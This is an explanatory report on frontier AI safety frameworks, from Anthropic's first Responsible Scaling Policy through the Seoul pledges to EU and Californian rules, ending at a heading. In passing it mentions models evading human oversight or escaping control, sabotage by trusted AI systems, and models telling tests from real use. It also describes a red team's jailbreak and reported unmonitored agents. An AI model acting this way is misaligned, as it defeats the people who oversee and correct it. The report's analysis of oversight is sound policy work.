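# Frontier AI safety frameworks: from the Seoul summit pledges to regulation in Europe and the United States

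## What a frontier AI safety framework contains

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published document on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. Frontier models are general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. These large-scale risks include a model guiding a terrorist through making a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

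The first frontier AI safety frameworks were voluntary. In May 2024, sixteen companies pledged at the AI Seoul Summit to write one, and since 2025 lawmakers in Europe and the United States have attached legal duties to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a framework should describe the company's practices for managing risk and justify the claim that those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. The justification is harder to write than the description, because it has to cover abilities that the company's models do not yet have.

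### Origins, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023 and credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR. Version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, that would not have happened without it. The company sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which could give some information on biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy and sustain themselves without human help. Anthropic did not define the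 higher levels immediately, but promised to write the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. It also promised to pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities.

The British Technology Secretary then asked other leading developers for similar safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the companies published them on 27 October (UK Government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). The same day, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which recommended but did not require "responsible capability scaling". Under this approach, companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, reassess the risk that remains, prepare to pause, and let outsiders verify that they follow the policy. Officials also proposed that a good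 threshold is one where several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to rate each model in each category from "low" to "critical", once without safeguards and once with them. It could deploy a model only if the model rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and develop it further only if it rated "high" or below.

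Google DeepMind's first framework appeared in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists it with the other two as the detailed policies that preceded the Seoul pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, compared the three that September in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He pointed out that DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and a range of possible safeguards, but left for later, case by case, the decision about which safeguards to match to which levels.

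### The if-then commitment

This matching is the core of the if-then commitment as Karnofsky described it, which has the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or will not proceed". Its appeal is partly political. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can sign the same promise, since the second group thinks it will require little beyond some testing. The commitment also gives a company a timetable. If its forecasters expect capability X in two years, its security team knows Y has to be ready by then.

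Stelling and colleagues ask for a stricter version, in which the company picks one measurable indicator of how dangerous the model is and another of how well the safeguards work. When the first indicator reaches its threshold, the second must reach its own, or the company must pause. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards would not meet this standard, because no measurement could show that the company had broken the promise.

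Karnofsky acknowledged that commitments of this form work best for dangers a company can foresee and prevent, and poorly for those that build up through many small incidents. They also do nothing about a competitor who makes no such promise. For that case he suggested an escape clause that lets a company drop its commitments if someone who ignores them is close to building a more capable model. The clause is understandable, but it makes a voluntary framework depend on how the least careful of the leading developers behaves.

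### The usual parts

Most frameworks support their if-then commitments with a similar set of components. The table gives METR's count of how many of the twelve companies included each component in December 2025. METR counted a component if it was present, however strong or weak its wording.

| Part | What the company sets out | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities call for new safeguards | 9 |
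| Full elicitation | How testers bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it keeps users from dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Security of the model | How it prevents theft | 11 |
| Rule for halting release | When it will not deploy | 9 |
| Rule for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
| Accountability | Who oversees all this | 12 |
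| Updates | How it revises the framework | 12 |

The frameworks share a format but differ in the risks they cover. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Automated research is included because a model that can do a researcher's job might speed up AI progress beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, which no longer include persuasion, while Google DeepMind has since added harmful manipulation to its framework. Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrates on more immediate harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

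Thresholds that look alike can use different baselines. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares its model with other publicly available research and tools. OpenAI's baseline is fixed, but Amazon's could rise as the tools on the market improve, and the same model might then seem to add less danger. Anthropic recognised this problem in 2023 and excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom". xAI instead measures refusals, and accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. This tests how well the refusals work, but gives little information about what the model could do without them.

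Evaluations test what a model can do. Their timing matters because a model improves between releases as engineers find better ways to use it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, called for a full assessment after roughly a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Testing has become less dependable. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

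A company needs two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, limit users' access to the model's dangerous abilities. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can train away the refusals, making the deployment safeguards worthless.

The same concern explains why a rule for stopping development is separate from a rule for stopping release. A thief can steal a model that has never reached the public, and a company can misuse one internally. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, while Amazon promises only to withhold the model from deployment. At the highest level in OpenAI's 2025 version, "Critical," the company stops further development until it has specified safeguards that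 would meet that standard.

Governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and who is informed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Outside checks are mostly planned rather than in place. Karnofsky found that the early policies included plans to commission external audits. The UK Government suggested that companies notify the authorities when a model meets a threshold and again before releasing it. Companies also revise their frameworks often, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since 2023.

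### An illustrative example, step by step

The company and model in this example are invented. The threshold and tests follow those Karnofsky worked through in his Carnegie Endowment paper.

The company first describes the danger it has in mind, which is that someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, wants to produce and release a catastrophically damaging biological weapon. Hardly anyone in that position would succeed alone. An expert adviser who could look at photographs of the work and answer questions might raise the chance of success, and the company worries that its next model could serve as that adviser. It sets its capability threshold where the model would give such a person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent.

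A conclusive test of whether the model has reached the threshold would involve releasing a weapon, so the company uses substitutes. It asks the model written questions, some taken from sessions in which human experts advised beginners. It also runs a laboratory trial in which beginners attempt comparable tasks with harmless materials, some with the model's help and some without. In both cases, the engineers use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and they give it good tools, because an attacker may manage to do the same.

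The written test is much easier than the real task, so a poor score is good evidence that the model is safe. A high score is only weak evidence of danger, because the model may have memorised similar questions or may fail in a laboratory. Suppose the model matches the experts on the written test, and beginners who use it do somewhat better in the trial. The company can then no longer show that the model falls well short of the threshold, though it has not shown that the model crosses it. It had planned for this by adding a buffer, so that its promise takes effect when a model comes near the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several real developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

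The "then" half now applies. The company trains the model to refuse requests for weapons advice, adds a second system to detect such requests, and moves the weights to an environment that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to break into. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, finds a jailbreak, a pattern of dialogue that gets around the refusals. The engineers fix the weakness, and the red team's second attempt fails.

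The company must then judge the residual risk, which is the risk left once the safeguards are working. The red team's failure is evidence that the safeguards hold, but a more patient attacker might succeed, and no test gives the exact probability. At Google DeepMind, staff set out the argument in a written safety case, which a governance body must find adequate before release. In the example, the decision-makers accept the case, release the model through the company's own servers, and continue monitoring for new jailbreaks. They would have refused release if the red team had kept succeeding. If the company had been unable to secure the weights, it should have paused training as the model approached the threshold and not even stored the model. Publishing the weights would be unacceptable in any of these cases, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the refusals.

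OpenAI went through part of this sequence in 2026, with cyberattacks in place of biology. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* it named the model as the first to meet the Critical threshold, which called for stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself between these two announcements. A company that writes its own thresholds can revise them while it is measuring a model against them, which is one reason outsiders have looked to the law.

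### Four things a law can do with a framework

Karnofsky expected voluntary frameworks to come first, then industry standards and outside audits, and then regulation perhaps two years later, once the practices had matured. Lawmakers moved sooner, with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 and California's SB 53 that September, both within about a year of his paper.

Rules on safety frameworks can impose four kinds of duty. A publication duty requires a company to publish its framework, or a part or summary of it. Outsiders can then read and compare companies' promises, but a company remains free to promise very little. A content duty requires the framework to cover certain subjects or meet certain criteria. The company can no longer leave out the awkward parts, though it could still write them well and ignore them. An adherence duty requires the company to follow its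 own framework, which makes breaking a promise a breach of law, but only if the promise was definite enough to break. A verification duty requires the company to let an auditor or regulator check the framework and its use. This matters because readers of the public document cannot see test results, security measures or internal decisions.

Legislators can combine these duties or leave some out. Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on listed subjects, so one provision covers publication, content and adherence. Companies that sign the EU Code must give their frameworks to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, but the public may not see the full text.

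An adherence duty on its own gives a company's lawyers a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". A content duty can discourage such vague wording if its criteria are specific, as when the Code requires measurable risk tiers. Companies have also begun to separate the document they work from and the document they file. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. When a company keeps two such documents, an adherence duty may cover only the one it wrote for the regulator.

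## The Seoul commitments of May 2024

When the AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024, only three companies had a detailed safety framework. Britain and South Korea hosted the summit together, six months after the meeting at Bletchley Park. On the first day, the UK government announced that the two countries had secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge in which sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework. The pledge drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy.

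The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). They were based in the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

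On the second day, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk and to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples of such risks: a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight. China attended but did not sign. Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe.

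### What the companies promised

The commitments run to fewer than a thousand words in AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The opening sets the only deadline, the summit in France, by which each company would publish a safety framework on severe risks. Eight numbered paragraphs follow under three "outcomes". Paragraphs I to V cover risk management, paragraph VI covers accountability, and paragraphs VII and VIII cover transparency.

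| Paragraph | What each company promises | What remains up to the company |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks across the model's life, including before deployment | Whether to assess before and during training, and whether to consider outside evaluations ("as appropriate") |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has crossed them | Where the thresholds lie, and how far its government has a say |
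| III | To explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased weights | How strong the safeguards must be |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model meets a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it | The judgement of how much risk remains |
| V | To keep improving its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To adhere to paragraphs I to V and assign roles and resources | Who inside the company checks |
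| VII | To be publicly transparent about how it carries out the pledge | What is too risky or too commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence | Whether outsiders take part ("if at all") |

Under paragraph II, companies commit to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The paragraph does not specify who decides what is intolerable, and in practice the company does. A company may define a threshold by the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or something else, so two companies could measure quite different things and both comply. The paragraph also requires each company to explain how it chose its thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. A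 definition at the end adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which would rule out a threshold too vague to test.

Paragraph IV is an if-then commitment. Once a model meets a threshold, the company may continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The paragraph makes no exception for a company whose competitors carry on, though Holden Karnofsky, writing a few months later, thought such an exception sensible.

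The opening of the text weakens this promise by allowing the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", provided that the companies tell the public and give reasons. A company whose next model is about to cross a threshold could change the threshold, publish an explanation, and still comply with the text. It could also keep the threshold and conclude that its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders would have no procedure for contesting either decision.

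The disclosure provisions have a similar gap. Companies should share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments (those of the countries where they are headquartered). None of the original sixteen companies is headquartered in Britain, so the British government, which did much to broker the pledge, had no special claim to the confidential information. South Korea had one only for Naver and Samsung.

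The commitments name no body to monitor the companies and set no penalty for breaking the pledge. For its article *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Four developers had already agreed, around the time of the Bletchley summit, to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given it that access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledge as an important step, but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

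### Who kept the promise

Several frameworks were still missing when the deadline passed with the opening of the French summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. This test was stricter than checking whether a company had published a framework, since Meta had published one and xAI had published a draft.

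METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list, showed twelve published frameworks in December 2025: those of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR had listed the same twelve publishers in March 2025, so companies that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks had still not published by the end of the year.

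The latest check, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades only two of the eight, Z.ai and Mistral. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, it reports that both had signed the pledge but still had no published framework.

Despite the Chinese signatories' silence, Chinese companies have made safety promises at home. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed domestic AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, in language that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar to the Seoul text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) quotes promises to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025 a nonprofit laboratory in Shanghai and the social enterprise Concordia AI went further and published a template framework for developers, which Chinese signatories could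 use to meet their Seoul promises. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk.

Publishing a framework is also not enough to satisfy paragraph IV. METR's December 2025 comparison of the twelve frameworks recorded which ones contain conditions for halting deployment and which contain conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contain both. Those of Amazon, Naver and xAI cover only deployment, those of Magic and Nvidia cover only development, and Cohere's covers neither. By this count, six of the twenty signatories had put the full Seoul promise to halt development and deployment into a framework.

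The Future of Life Institute found that four of those six, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer, but the changes are in public documents that anyone can compare. Paragraph IV contains no condition about competitors, so adding one is hard to reconcile with it, although a company could answer that its approach had evolved and that it had given its reasons.

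The best-known accusation of a breach concerned transparency. In April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google also did not answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

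The lawmakers had a good case based on the pledge's purpose, but its wording supported them less. Paragraph VII requires public transparency but sets no deadline, so a company that publishes its safety report weeks after releasing the model can say it has complied. Google's silence about government testing is less consistent with paragraph VIII, because a company should explain how governments take part or say that they do not. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and publicity was the only sanction available.

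### What later summits did with the pledge

Before the Paris summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* argued that the summits' credibility depended on participants fulfilling the safety commitments they had already made, and asked for progress updates, particularly on the companies' frameworks. But France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the leaders concentrated on investment and adoption. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* concluded that the summit, which was supposed to build on Seoul's promises about thresholds and evaluations, "ignored them entirely". The governments' half of Donelan's division of labour also lapsed in Paris, leaving the companies' own thresholds as the only ones.

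The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which cover other subjects. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reported that companies agreed to help collect evidence on how people use AI, to inform policies on jobs and other matters, and to support evaluations in more languages and contexts. Neither commitment covers thresholds or the conditions for stopping. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described a wider shift in the agenda, from safety towards the spread of AI and its use in economic development.

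Private organisations have taken over the follow-up. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI promised to track what participants had agreed at each summit, including Seoul, and how far they had carried it out. It can publish its findings, but like the Midas Project, it must rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose.

### The White House commitments as a comparison

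The Seoul commitments followed a similar pledge in the United States. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as red-teaming, information sharing and the security of model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The Seoul text repeats most of these promises in a paragraph on current best practice.

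In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored every company on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers did not count leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

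The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

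These figures measure disclosure and are a less certain guide to conduct. A zero on weight security means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The yes-or-no scoring also gives minimal and thorough efforts the same point. The study cannot establish whether the pledge changed anything, because it does not measure what the companies would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this uncertainty to the commitments' vague wording and the lack of any mechanism to monitor the companies or inform the public.

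The Seoul pledge has the same weaknesses but improves on the earlier one by requiring a document. The effect is visible in weight security. Cohere, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero on that commitment in the White House study, and by December 2025 all three had frameworks with a section on protecting weights. METR's count shows only that these sections exist, so it is evidence of better disclosure but not necessarily of better security.

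Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had also signed the White House commitments. Eight of those ten published a framework, compared with four of the other ten. The numbers are small, but voluntary pledges seem to work best on large companies already under public scrutiny, since a company with less of a reputation to protect can sign and do nothing.

### A weak pledge, or a first draft for legislators

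On one reading, the Seoul commitments were too weak to bind anyone. Eight companies got the benefit of signing and faced no penalty for failing to publish a framework. Those that did publish chose their own thresholds and often wrote them loosely. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it has kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) names only Anthropic and G42 as having committed to commission an outside review of whether they follow their own frameworks.

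The pledge can also be judged by what came after it. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after Seoul, and legislators then had a type of document they could attach duties to. Some of the later rules closely resemble the pledge. Companies agreed in Seoul to set thresholds that someone could assess, and the EU Code asks for risk tiers that "are measurable". They also agreed to adhere to their commitments, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Zhang and colleagues see the European and American rules as converging on such frameworks, and recommend that China make them mandatory too.

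It is harder to establish that Seoul caused any of this, because the idea and three working examples existed before the summit and legislators could have copied those. The pledge probably made the laws easier to pass. A company that had publicly promised to write a framework, set thresholds and follow them would have found it hard to argue that a law requiring the same was unworkable.

The first reading better describes the Seoul commitments as a restraint on companies, and the second better describes their place in the history of regulation. Mistral, for example, had published no framework two years after signing in Seoul, but it has also signed the EU Code, which requires it to write one.

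## Anthropic's framework and its separate compliance document

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in 2023 and now maintains two. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and since a rewrite in February 2026, its promises to delay a dangerous model depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework, which dates from December 2025, to meet legal requirements, beginning with those of California's SB 53.

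### How the promise to pause worked

Under version 1.0 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic tested its models at least every three months for signs that they were approaching the next safety level. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in computing power below the threshold. If the next level's safeguards were not ready by then, the promise to pause applied. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes that promise as covering both development and deployment.

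These specific numbers made it possible to tell when Anthropic had missed them. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody could predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls had posed minimal risk at most. It concluded that it should track compliance better, but also that the policy needed more flexibility.

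Version 2.0, published the same month, was more flexible. It extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It also redefined a safety level as a set of safeguards rather than a class of models. Each capability threshold now had its own required safeguards, so a model that was dangerous in biology would not automatically need protections designed for another risk. Anthropic had to make a case that its model was far enough below each threshold, instead of passing tests chosen in advance.

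These changes left the promise to pause in place. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The promise was never quite unconditional, however. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and put the world at serious risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

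Anthropic loosened two other commitments in the spring of 2025, shortly before it first released a model with level 3 safeguards. In March it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May it stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent model theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that a biological attacker was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. When the model, Claude Opus 4, came out that month, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

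### What version 3.0 changed

The rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated the measures it expects to take regardless of what other companies do from those it believes the whole industry needs. It will advocate for the industry-wide measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table shows the division in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December.

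| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its level 3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| A model replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
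| Widely trusted AI systems could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI automates research, or dramatically accelerates it | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, assess alignment and improve its own red-teaming | A strong argument that state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

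The last two columns differ little in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation, but they differ widely in the last row, on automated research. The recommended security there is roughly level 4 of the five levels defined by the think tank RAND, enough to make theft unlikely even by well-resourced attackers. Anthropic plans to research unusual ways of reaching very high security, but it does not promise to have that security before it builds the model.

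The promise to delay is now in an appendix, and it applies in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. A third commitment, to copy a competitor's better safeguard if doing so costs Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, need not involve delay.

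Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is where a pause would be most damaging to Anthropic and perhaps most needed. The promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help develop a new biological weapon, but could not replace Anthropic's researchers, would not trigger either promise to delay.

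Version 3.1 of the policy clarifies that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also decide when to end it.

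### The reasons for the rewrite, and the objections

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

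Measurement was also a problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the main threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If-then commitments need reasonably clear conditions. Their required responses caused problems too, because Anthropic had found lists of controls for future models too rigid. Under the new recommendations, a developer should therefore provide a convincing argument but can choose how to achieve safety.

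The Future of Life Institute counted Anthropic among the companies that had weakened or dropped their unilateral pledges to pause. GovAI had worries about the rewrite but defended part of it. The collective action argument is weaker than it first appears, because version 2.2 already had an exception for reckless competitors. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the rule and used the exception if such a competitor emerged. Instead, the rewrite releases Anthropic from its promise even if no competitor has acted recklessly.

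The company's better defence is that the new policy requires it to explain its decisions. If it decides to proceed partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must publish its analysis of those competitors, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive needs the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help choose its directors. These procedures could restrain the company only if the board and the trust are willing to refuse.

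### Risk Reports and public goals

Anthropic committed to publish more in exchange for the looser promises. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and the more dangerous of the models it uses only internally. For each threat, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are no safer.

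A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, not "hard commitments". One goal was to find more serious jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system. Anthropic graded this result itself, but the goal was specific enough that the company could have missed it.

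Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contained information that a company would be reluctant to publish. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported the admission that the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Risk Report also revealed a model, called Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, a sceptic who came to value these reports for what they disclose, lists further cases in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

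The gap in the filters began while the stricter version 2.2 was in force. It may not have been a breach, since Anthropic had allowed different safeguards, including access controls and monitoring, for sufficiently trusted users. The Risk Report revealed the gap, which the promise to pause had not done. This is good evidence that regular disclosure is useful, but it does not show that a company had to drop its promise to pause before it could disclose regularly.

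Four revisions followed between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 added a requirement that Anthropic disclose each redaction in a public report, but it reduced access inside the company. At least 200 employees must now receive the full text, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received it.

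The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. A model crosses it if it replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress takes one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and more efficient algorithms each contribute a factor of three in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean two ninefold gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain.

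Version 3.4 made this threshold harder to trigger. Anthropic does not consider it crossed if AI is dramatically speeding up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. It argues that a steady trend may well continue, and that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration. The argument is reasonable, but the August Risk Report assessed the company's models as of 15 July, one week after the revision took effect.

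### The Frontier Compliance Framework
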